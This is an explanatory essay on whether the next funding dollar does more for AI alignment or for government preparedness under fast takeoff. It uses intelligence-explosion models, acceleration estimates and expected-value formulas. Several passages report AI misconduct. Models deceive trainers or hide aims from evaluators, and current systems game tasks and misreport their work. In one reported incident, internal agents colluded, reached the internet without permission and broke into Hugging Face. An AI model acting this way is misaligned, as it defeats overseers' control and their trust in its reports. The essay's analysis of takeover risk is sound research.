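# Institutional preparedness or technical alignment: where the next dollar does more if AI takes off fast

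## Fast takeoff and the two kinds of spending

Private foundations and governments fund two broad kinds of work meant to make the arrival of very capable AI go well, and the two compete for money. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Institutional preparedness means the powers, staff, information channels and plans that governments and other bodies set up beforehand so they can act quickly when AI advances.

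A funder choosing between institutional preparedness and technical alignment wants to know the marginal value of each, meaning the good that one more dollar would do given what others already spend. This can differ greatly from the field's overall importance, since a vital field may have more money than people to hire. Marginal value also depends on how fast AI improves. A law that takes two years to pass will arrive in time if AI needs ten years to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, but too late to help if AI needs four months. Experiments on AI models take time too, so a sudden acceleration would limit what either kind of spending could achieve, and it is far from obvious which it would limit more.

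### What each dollar buys

Developers train a modern AI model on huge amounts of data and reward it for good results, but what it learns can differ from what they meant to teach. A model might learn, for instance, to behave well only when there are signs that someone is checking. An alignment grant could pay a research group to look for this. The group would set up situations in which a model does better by deceiving its trainers, compare the model's stated reasons with its actions, and look for changes to training that end the deception instead of just hiding it.

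Preparedness money buys capacity before it is needed. A trained government evaluation team can test within days whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks or carry out AI research, and explain the result to a minister. An emergency plan specifies in advance who may order a data centre to stop a training run, and whom that person calls first. A reporting duty requires companies to tell a regulator how much of their research they have handed over to AI systems. A private foundation cannot create legal powers itself, so it funds the people who draft the rule, argue for it or train the evaluators.

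Preparedness is one part of governance, the set of laws, policies, agreements and company rules that steer AI. A privacy rule for chatbots, for example, is governance but does little to help a government act in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use "preparedness" more broadly. They argue against the view that the outcome depends entirely on alignment, and the steps they recommend taking now include spreading data centres across democratic countries, removing bureaucratic barriers to governments' use of advanced AI tools, and starting work on property law for space.

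The two kinds of spending are hardest to separate in evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, measures how long a task AI agents can complete and probes the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. This work is technical, but METR also partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Standards also involve both kinds of spending, because a rule that a company must show a model to be safe before using it requires someone to invent a test that can show this. Protecting models from theft preserves both time for researchers and options for governments, and a fellowship programme may send one graduate to an AI company and the next to a ministry. Mixed cases can be sorted by what would be missing without the grant, either knowledge of how to make models behave as intended or an institution's ability to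 act on that knowledge.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, defined the speed of AI takeoff by the time between the first system near human level and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. A fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one takes years or decades. They also allowed a second endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work. A system might outthink every living scientist long before anyone has built the robots and changed the licensing rules that would let machines do most paid work, so people who disagree about takeoff speed sometimes have different endpoints in mind.

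The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is the prospect of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of advances take months or less. The fullest recent treatment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper focuses on software, meaning better algorithms, training data and code. A company can use an improved model to develop its successor almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

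### The feedback loop and the returns to research effort

As AI systems get better at AI research, they add to the workforce doing it. The bigger workforce builds better systems, which add to the workforce again.

OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's models do.

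A bigger workforce speeds up progress only if the remaining problems do not get harder even faster. To weigh the two effects, Chan and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the amount of effective research labour:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps at any one time; it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all of the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, because better software supplies more research labour. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of $A$ proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if their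 ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, the returns to research effort, is larger than 1.

In this model, doubling the research workforce eventually multiplies the quality of the software by $2^r$. If $r$ is below 1, twice the researchers yield less than twice the quality, so the workforce grows by less each round and progress fades. If $r$ is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate. While $r$ is above 1, each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before, but $r$ cannot stay above 1 forever because computation has physical limits.

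Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of $r$, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With those values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software progress currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would therefore take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

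Those 17 months start at full automation, which no company has reached. The result is also sensitive to $r$. With $\beta$ held at 1.01, the same arithmetic gives about two and a half years if $r$ is 1.2 and about nine months if it is 1.9. The estimates of $r$ are uncertain enough that two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38, so the data don't rule out a loop that fizzles out.

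Estimates of $r$ may be biased in either direction. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from the extra chips, which would make the true $r$ lower than estimated. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, and counting those would make $r$ higher. Economists have also tested equations of this kind mostly on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows how well they hold at the speed of a fast takeoff.

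Chan and colleagues consider four frictions. One is diminishing returns, which $r$ measures, and another is the supply of computing power and data. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the same chips, and the limited evidence available suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, computing power is less of an obstacle. Which is true remains unsettled, and this may be the most important open question in the argument. Data is less of a problem in coding and mathematics, where a model can generate attempts and check them automatically, than in biology, where checking requires slow laboratory experiments.

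The third friction is that some research tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this, but there are no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate. The last is waiting time. A large training run can take three months or more, however capable the people or machines that planned it. Developers can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though it is unclear how much.

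### How much AI research AI already does

AI systems have taken over much of the routine work inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, so the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision is more informative. That share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. OpenAI and Google give no comparable percentages, but both describe AI assistance in nearly all of their technical work.

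AI systems can also handle increasingly long tasks. In 2023 the best systems managed research tasks that take a person seconds; now they manage some that take hours or days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR test in which one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, could handle at least 16 hours' worth of work, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. If the recent trend continues, systems would be able to handle projects of several months by mid-2028. Current systems still sometimes cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve.

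None of this directly shows how much faster AI itself improves as a result. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 after METR had eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR also ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an alternative explanation. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores alone, the speed-up is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the report as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI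 to speed up its own development?*

Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Enough about the benchmark scores is public for outsiders to dispute them, as Toby Ord has. One of the recent models, Mythos, came out of a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports that Ord gets a pace of about 1.4 times after allowing for the jump. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. Anthropic employees guess that the latest model makes them about 12 times as productive, but this deserves little weight because it comes from informal polls, and METR itself treated it as very weak evidence.

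A speedup of either 1.4 or 2 times falls well short of an intelligence explosion. Even at double the pace, a year of progress takes six months, and people still direct the work. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The calculation with $r$ describes what happens once AI no longer needs people for those contributions. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that finding.

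Anthropic set its own threshold at the point where AI help doubles the pace of capability gains. On November 10 it declared in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expects to build. Its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, says that model probably does not meet the threshold. Such signals can come late for institutions that hope to act on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the company's early-warning threshold.

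### Whether fast research means fast change

Faster AI research does not necessarily change the rest of the world equally fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. In their example from medicine, AI may well find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless trials are reformed. The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are.

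Kapoor and colleagues also doubt some of the evidence for the loop. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and they see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers flatly rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues can point to an automated system whose paper passed peer review, but that was at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer. The objection also applies to METR's doubling, which rests on easily graded tasks. But benchmarks can also understate progress. METR notes that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests has accelerated little, even while AI has begun to solve Millennium Prize Problems, some of the hardest in the subject.

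This view also favours funding institutions, but for a different reason. Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as only one of many defences, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. If they are right, there is time to gradually reform the bodies that run medicine, work and government, and an emergency plan for a takeoff lasting a few months looks less urgent.

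MacAskill and Moorhouse also start from the premise that institutions are slow, but draw the opposite lesson. If technology speeds up tenfold and people do not, they argue, the effect is the same as if technology kept its old pace and everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In some fields, bottlenecks would slow the remedies more than the dangers. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could help design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. They grant that supply chains, experiments and regulation might slow down even superhuman systems, and that AI might surpass people in a few narrow fields first, which would give society more time to respond.

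The bottlenecks therefore slow some harms more than others. Job losses and new drugs have to pass through employers, hospitals and regulators, but an AI system can escape its developer's control without going through any of them. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its internal agents were supposed to be working on security tests in isolation from one another. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

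## How to compare a governance dollar with an alignment dollar

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. Advanced AI could also go badly with people still in charge, for instance if a few officials used obedient AI systems to seize power. Alignment research mostly aims to prevent takeover, while much of governance concerns how people would run a world without a takeover. To compare the value of another dollar spent on each, a funder needs a single measure that covers both dangers, such as the expected value of the future.

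### Two sides of a rectangle

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws the expected value of the future as a rectangle. One side is $a$, the chance of avoiding takeover. The other is $g$, the value of the future if there is no takeover. The area is the expected value:

$$V = a \times g$$

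On this scale, 0 is a worthless future and 1 is about the best future anyone could achieve. If $a$ is 0.6 and $g$ is 0.5, the future is worth 0.3 on average.

The formula simplifies by assigning a takeover zero value. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses the same product for all existential catastrophes and acknowledges that, on many moral views, a world under misaligned AI would be worth slightly more than nothing. It therefore treats any future within a tenth of a percentage point of zero as worthless. It sets the top of the scale at a future so good that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one.

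Spending can lengthen either side of the rectangle. Forethought defines "takeover impact" as the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by $g$, and "trajectory impact" as the increase in $g$ multiplied by $a$. Its examples of work with trajectory impact are preventing AI-enabled coups and improving how well a society reasons about what is true. Each kind of work is worth more when the other side is long. For example, preventing a takeover achieves little if a dictatorship follows, and a well-designed constitution is useless if AI systems take over before it comes into force.

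Forethought drew the rectangle to study whether to plan for AI that arrives soon or late. We can also use it to compare two budgets, with alignment money $x$ raising $a$ and governance money $y$ raising $g$. Some governance work also prevents takeover, and a separate term, introduced later, accounts for it.

### The rule for the next dollar

Let $a'$ be the amount that one more dollar of alignment money adds to $a$, and $g'$ the amount that one more dollar of governance money adds to $g$. The alignment dollar then adds $a'g$ to the value of the future, and the governance dollar adds $ag'$. Governance wins if $ag'$ is larger than $a'g$. Dividing both by $ag$ gives

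$$\frac{g'}{g} > \frac{a'}{a}$$

So a dollar does more good when spent on whichever factor it raises by the larger percentage. Raising $a$ from 0.20 to 0.22 does as much good as raising $g$ from 0.50 to 0.55, because each is a 10% gain.

This makes disagreements over how good the future will be matter somewhat less. Two contributors to the Forethought note estimated $g$ for a world in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, one at 0.21 and the other at 0.044. Each multiplied four guesses: the chances that the world avoids an extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values hold power, and that those people don't go astray when they reflect on their values or bargain with others. Most of the gap comes from the guess about good enough values, which one put at 57% and the other at 16%.

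Suppose that a programme against coups adds four percentage points to the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, which the two put at 76% and 80%. That raises $g$ by about 5% on either estimate, so the two could agree on whether the programme beats an alignment grant, even though one of them expects a future worth almost five times as much. They would disagree if the programme added a fixed amount to $g$, say 0.01, regardless of its starting value. Anyone estimating what governance money achieves should say whether it raises $g$ proportionally or by a fixed amount.

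### Why each doubling might add the same

Nobody has measured how $a$ or $g$ responds to money. People often assume that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of total spending adds about the same benefit. Going from $100 million to $200 million then does as much good as going from $200 million to $400 million, and the average dollar in the second step does half as much. If a doubling of alignment money adds an amount $A$ to $a$, one more dollar adds $A/(x \ln 2)$, or about $1.44A/x$.

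Cotton-Barratt, whose definition of takeoff speed came up earlier, gave an argument for this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Imagine a problem that remains unsolved until total spending reaches some threshold, where nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. It is then reasonable to think the threshold about as likely to lie between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. If $L$ and $H$ are the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, the chance that a total of $R$ is enough is

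$$P(R) = \frac{\ln(R/L)}{\ln(H/L)}$$

A range from $100 million to $100 billion contains about ten doublings, so each doubling adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. The next dollar adds $1/(R\ln(H/L))$. If the field has already spent $R$ without success, everyone can rule out the lower thresholds, and the chance added by the next dollar rises to $1/(R\ln(H/R))$. Until $R$ gets close to $H$, that chance still depends mainly on $1/R$.

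Cotton-Barratt was mainly thinking of research questions, but he suggests that the argument may also apply to political lobbying. A bill either passes or fails, so money that leaves it one vote short achieves nothing. But if a funder has no idea how much persuasion the bill needs, their estimate of its chance of passing rises smoothly with spending. The argument fails when people know something about the cost. For example, a project might require $50 million of routine work, in which case the first few million achieve nothing alone. The formula also assumes that a solution exists, so if there is only a 50% chance that one does, every figure halves.

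Cotton-Barratt has a second argument that applies to fields containing many problems, as alignment and governance do. Suppose a field has about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and the hard ones are no more valuable to solve than the easy ones. Solving all the problems at one level then takes ten times as much effort as at the level below, for the same benefit, so returns are roughly logarithmic. To test how well this holds if people work on every problem at once, he modeled 100 equally valuable problems in a spreadsheet, each 5% harder than the last. When effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the return on extra effort fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

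Drug development provides some evidence for logarithmic returns. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) notes that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly over time, while research spending has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, although other things could too. The approximation is worst at the very start and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields, but in young ones the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total, so returns declined more slowly. Preparing governments for a fast takeoff is probably a young field in this sense, so money for it may keep its value for longer than the logarithmic rule implies.

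*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if excellent funding opportunities are rare and mediocre ones plentiful, following a power law, the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to $R^{-\eta}$, where $R$ is the amount of money spent. Returns are logarithmic when $\eta$ equals 1, so doubling the money halves the value of the next dollar. Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, has used an $\eta$ of 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, which means that doubling the money lowers that value by only 23%. For grantmaking in general, it treats returns as logarithmic by default. In a reply to the essay, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards the logarithmic rule for research breakthroughs, but thought a power law might better fit opportunities to fund research, since a funder who advertises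 can always find more mediocre proposals.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are fictional. The world spends $600 million on alignment and $200 million on governance. The chance of avoiding takeover is 0.6, and the future without takeover is worth 0.5. Doubling alignment spending would add 0.03 to $a$, and doubling governance spending would add 0.02 to $g$.

The alignment doubling raises $a$ by 5% and costs $600 million, which works out at 0.83% per $100 million. The governance doubling raises $g$ by only 4%, but it costs $200 million, so it achieves 2% per $100 million. The governance dollar therefore does 2.4 times as much good. With $B$ for the amount that a doubling of governance money adds to $g$, the general formula is

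$$\frac{\text{value of a governance dollar}}{\text{value of an alignment dollar}} = \frac{a}{g}\times\frac{B}{A}\times\frac{x}{y}$$

Here that is $1.2 \times 0.67 \times 3 = 2.4$. The three factors are the importance, tractability and neglectedness that funders use to choose between causes. *Importance* is what a solution would be worth, and *tractability* is how much progress a given percentage increase in resources brings. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines *neglectedness* as the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources. In the example, governance leads only because it is more neglected. With equal budgets the ratio would be 0.8, and alignment would be slightly ahead.

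If takeoff is fast, institutions have so little time to act that doubling governance money adds only 0.005 to $g$, and the chance of avoiding takeover, $a$, drops to 0.4. The ratio becomes $0.8 \times 0.17 \times 3 = 0.4$, so a dollar does 2.5 times as much for alignment as for governance. The ratio is a sixth of its earlier value. A factor of four comes from the smaller gain per doubling, and the remaining 1.5 comes from the lower $a$, since money spent on improving a world without takeover is wasted more often when takeover is more likely.

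This version of the example is unfair to governance in one respect, because it keeps the gain from doubling alignment money at 0.03 even though a fast takeoff would limit research too. If a fast takeoff cut that gain below 0.012, governance would be ahead again. A funder who has shown that institutions are slow therefore still has to estimate how much a fast takeoff would limit research.

The budgets could also change. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), the value of an extra dollar depends on $x$, which is everything the problem will have received by the time anyone needs the solution. A sudden takeoff would reduce that total in both fields. If it reduced both by the same proportion, $x/y$ would still be 3 and the comparison would stay the same, unless alarmed governments then put a lot of money into only one of the fields.

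Finally, suppose researchers have nearly solved alignment. The chance of avoiding takeover is 0.95, and another doubling of alignment money adds only 0.005. Institutions have time to act, so the governance gain is back at 0.02. The ratio is $1.9 \times 4 \times 3$, so a governance dollar does about 23 times as much good as an alignment dollar.

| Fictional case ($g$ = 0.5) | $a$ | Added to $a$ by doubling alignment money | Added to $g$ by doubling governance money | Better use of the next dollar | Best split of $800M: alignment / governance |
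|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Governance, 2.4 to 1 | $455M / $345M |
| Fast takeoff | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.005 | Alignment, 2.5 to 1 | $705M / $95M |
| Alignment nearly solved | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.02 | Governance, 23 to 1 | $100M / $700M |

The logarithmic assumption has a limited effect on the ratios, because the example fixes what a doubling would achieve at today's budgets. If governance followed the gentler curve with $\eta = 0.375$ and alignment stayed logarithmic, the starting ratio would fall from 2.4 to 1.9. The shape of the curve matters more for the best split in the last column, since it determines how quickly an advantage disappears as money moves between the two fields.

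### Spending until the returns are equal

Governance's lead of 2.4 to 1 justifies moving some money from alignment to governance, but not all of it. Each dollar moved makes the next governance dollar a little less useful and the next alignment dollar a little more useful. Moving money does good until the two are equally useful, which in the starting case happens at about $455 million for alignment and $345 million for governance. Alignment keeps the larger budget, even though the next dollar should go to governance at the outset. A small donor can give to whichever field's next dollar does more good, since a few million dollars would hardly change the ratio, but a funder that supplies most of a field's money has to think about when to stop moving it.

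Economists call this principle equalising marginal returns. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy applied it to global health, using a hypothetical choice between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. Malaria kills far more children, and a year of preventive medicine costs between $5 and $6.50 per child. A funder would start with the most cost-effective malaria work and continue until another dollar there saved no more children than a dollar spent on cancer. From then on it would fund both, though in practice no foundation is rich enough to reach that point.

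Ranking problems by importance can give a different answer. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. If the best possible future is worth 1, removing all risk to survival would add 0.02 in expected value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80%, would add 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). By this measure, the future's shortfall in quality is a problem 36 times as large as the risk to survival.

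That comparison is between solving each problem completely, which no grant does. MacAskill himself thinks the strongest argument against putting the quality of the future first is doubt about its tractability, and he concludes only that the two problems are of broadly similar priority. In the fictional example, raising the governance budget from $200 million to $1 billion, without changing the size of either problem or anything else, would put alignment ahead by about 2 to 1.

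One weakness of marginal comparisons is that they take existing opportunities as given. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that the organisation has historically tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, but now wants to focus more on larger ambitions. Many of its best grants had no recipient at first, so staff had to recruit a founder or more or less build an organisation. In the example, such work increases $A$ or $B$, the amount that a doubling can achieve. A funder that looks only at the applications it receives would miss this work, which matters most where there are few organisations.

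### Money for stopping development

Governance can also act on takeover directly. If developers cannot make a system safe, a government might stop them from finishing or releasing it. Let $h$ be the chance that it does so in time. Takeover then requires two failures, one of alignment and one of the attempt to halt development, and the value of the future becomes

$$V = [1-(1-a)(1-h)]\,g$$

With $a$ at 0.4 and $h$ at 0.1, the chance of takeover is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, and the chance of avoiding it rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

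Governance money now has two uses. The power to halt development helps only if alignment fails, so adding to $h$ is worth less as $a$ rises, in proportion to $1-a$. Preparing for the world after alignment helps only if there is no takeover, so adding to $g$ is worth more as $a$ rises. With $h$ at 0.1 and $g$ at 0.5, one more percentage point of each is worth the following.

| Chance that alignment succeeds ($a$) | Value of one point added to $h$ | Value of one point added to $g$ |
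|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0045 | 0.0019 |
| 0.40 | 0.0030 | 0.0046 |
| 0.95 | 0.00025 | 0.0096 |

A point of $h$ and a point of $g$ add equal value when $a$ is about 0.29. Below that, a point of $h$ is the better buy, provided it costs no more than a point of $g$. With $h$ in the formula, pessimism about alignment therefore favours spending on inspectors and emergency powers over work on how to share the wealth that aligned AI would create. Under the simpler formula $V = ag$, somebody who considers alignment nearly hopeless might conclude that governance is hopeless too, since there would be little left to govern.

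Halting money also competes with alignment money, and here the comparison runs through the chances of failure. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), study risks that have to break through several defences in turn. Because the chances of getting past each defence multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk. They advise funders to ask which chance they can halve most often, and to ignore the absolute size of each change. In the present formula the chances are $1-a$ and $1-h$, so the halting dollar beats the alignment dollar if

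$$\frac{h'}{1-h} > \frac{a'}{1-a}$$

where $h'$ is the amount that one more dollar adds to $h$. With $a$ at 0.4 and $h$ at 0.1, a funder could halve the risk of takeover either by raising $a$ to 0.7 or by raising $h$ to 0.55. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a chance of failure close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. Their example is a large asteroid that has already struck. Little could then keep the damage from becoming global, so it makes more sense to spend on deflecting asteroids beforehand and on securing food supplies. By the same reasoning, despair about alignment supports paying for a halt only if a halt is less hopeless. A fast takeoff puts that in doubt, because somebody has to notice the danger and give the order within weeks. For funders with large budgets they recommend paying for every layer of defence, since the easy improvements in any one layer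 soon run out.

The halting term makes some optimistic assumptions. A world that stops development gets the same $g$ as a world that solves alignment, although the halt might last only a year before the danger returned. Powers strong enough to close data centres could also be abused, which would lower $g$. Multiplying $1-a$ by $1-h$ is correct only if the two failures are independent. A model that hides its aims from the researchers who train it may also hide them from government evaluators. Alignment and the halt would then tend to fail together, and the true chance of takeover would be higher than the formula gives. It could also be lower, since a model that misbehaves openly could prompt a government to act.

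### Where the formula can mislead

Some grants raise both $a$ and $g$. An evaluation team that catches a deceptive model lowers the risk of takeover, and the same team might help prevent a coup by discovering that a model secretly obeys one executive. Forethought acknowledges that many strategies have both benefits. At $a = 0.6$ and $g = 0.5$, a grant that adds 0.01 to each is worth about 0.011, roughly twice the value of either improvement alone. A funder who files the grant under "alignment" or "governance" will therefore count only about half of its value.

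Some spending does harm. Alignment research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development, which lowers $a$ if safety work cannot keep pace. It can also raise $a$ while lowering $g$, because a dictator would want AI systems that reliably follow orders. A badly written law might burden safety researchers with paperwork or give one company a monopoly. The rule still works with negative numbers, but logarithmic curves only rise, so using them assumes that spending never backfires. Spending can also achieve almost nothing. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* warns funders that work close to what AI companies already have an incentive to do may often make little difference. In that case the company would have paid for the work itself, and the grant only frees the company's money for something else.

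Another problem is that $a$ and $g$ may be linked. An alignment grant makes a difference only in worlds that would otherwise have suffered a takeover, and those may be badly run in other ways. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run one, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future is worth 0.19. In the badly run one, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 0.01. The average future is worth 0.10. But if a grant prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it did so in the badly run world, so the future it saved is worth only 0.019 on average. In this example, preventing a catastrophe is about a fifth as valuable as the simple product implies. The same applies to money for a halt.

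A link in the other direction is possible. If very capable AI turns out to need very little computing power, takeover becomes more likely, but a future without takeover can also achieve more with the same resources. Forethought finds this less convincing, though it calls the question debatable. A fivefold correction would outweigh alignment's 2.5 to 1 lead in the fast-takeoff example. However, the fivefold figure comes from invented numbers, and nobody knows how closely good government and low takeover risk are correlated.

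The inputs to this comparison are all guesses. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the inputs to a similar model, which compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives later. Five people answered, and their estimates of how many times more resources the later problem would receive in total ranged from 1.4 to 30. He found that replacing one person's numbers with another's could reverse the conclusion. Forethought's two estimators say they might have ranked their scenarios differently on another day, and they put more weight on the idea of multiplying the two factors than on their results.

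Because the inputs are so uncertain, it helps to work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. In the starting case, governance stays ahead as long as doubling its budget adds more than 0.0083 to $g$, less than half of the 0.02 in the example. With fast takeoff, and the gain from alignment money still at 0.03, doubling the governance budget would need to add more than 0.0125. A funder who cannot say whether the true figure is 0.02 or 0.03 may still have a view on whether $200 million more for governance, with only months to use what the money bought, would make the future one percentage point better.

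## What institutional preparation changes when time is short

To stop a dangerous AI project, a government has to notice the danger, decide what to do about it and then carry out the decision. All of this must fit inside the response window, which is the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the moment when action comes too late. If $D$, $C$ and $I$ are the months that detection, decision and implementation take, and $W$ is the length of the window, the response arrives in time only if

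$$D + C + I \leq W$$

A fast takeoff reduces $W$. Spending on preparedness reduces the left side, because officials do work in the years before an emergency that they would otherwise have to do during it.

### Three windows

The numbers in this example are invented. An unprepared government takes 24 months to respond: six to find out what is happening inside the AI companies, ten to agree on a law and pass it, and eight to hire inspectors and enforce it. A prepared government already has reporting rules, legal powers, trained staff and a plan. It takes four months: one to detect the problem, one to decide and two to implement.

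| Response window | Unprepared government (24 months) | Prepared government (4 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | In time, with 12 months to spare | In time, with 32 months to spare |
| 12 months | 12 months late | In time, with 8 months to spare |
| 2 months | 22 months late | 2 months late |

In the 36-month window, preparation helps because the prepared government acts 20 months sooner and has time for another attempt if its first fails. In the 12-month window, preparation is decisive because only the prepared government acts in time. In the two-month window it is useless, since both governments act too late.

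The value of preparation therefore doesn't fall steadily as takeoff gets faster. Suppose a funder gives the three windows chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, from longest to shortest. Preparation is then decisive 30% of the time. If new evidence of a fast takeoff changes the chances to 20%, 50% and 30%, preparation becomes more valuable, because it is now decisive half of the time. Only a more extreme shift, say to 5%, 20% and 75%, makes it less valuable than at the start. In the previous section's fictional example, a fast takeoff cut the gain from governance money to a quarter, which fits a two-month window much better than a one-year window.

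Partial preparation may achieve nothing. If the window is 12 months, a government that has prepared only its early warning still needs 19 months to respond. It needs 15 if it has prepared only the legal powers, and 18 if it has prepared only the staff and plans. Legal powers combined with either of the others are enough, but early warning and staff without the powers take 13 months, which is too long. If the 24 months were split differently, different combinations might be enough. In any split, though, a grant makes the response succeed only if the months it saves bring the total below the length of the window.

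### Protection that needs no new decision

Some protections, such as rules already in force, work even in a two-month window because nobody has to decide anything once the emergency begins. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require outside evaluation of AI systems before a company uses them internally, or limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. A company that reached the limit would have to wait while officials caught up, which would lengthen the window. The limit would work only if somebody could measure capabilities reliably and the company obeyed.

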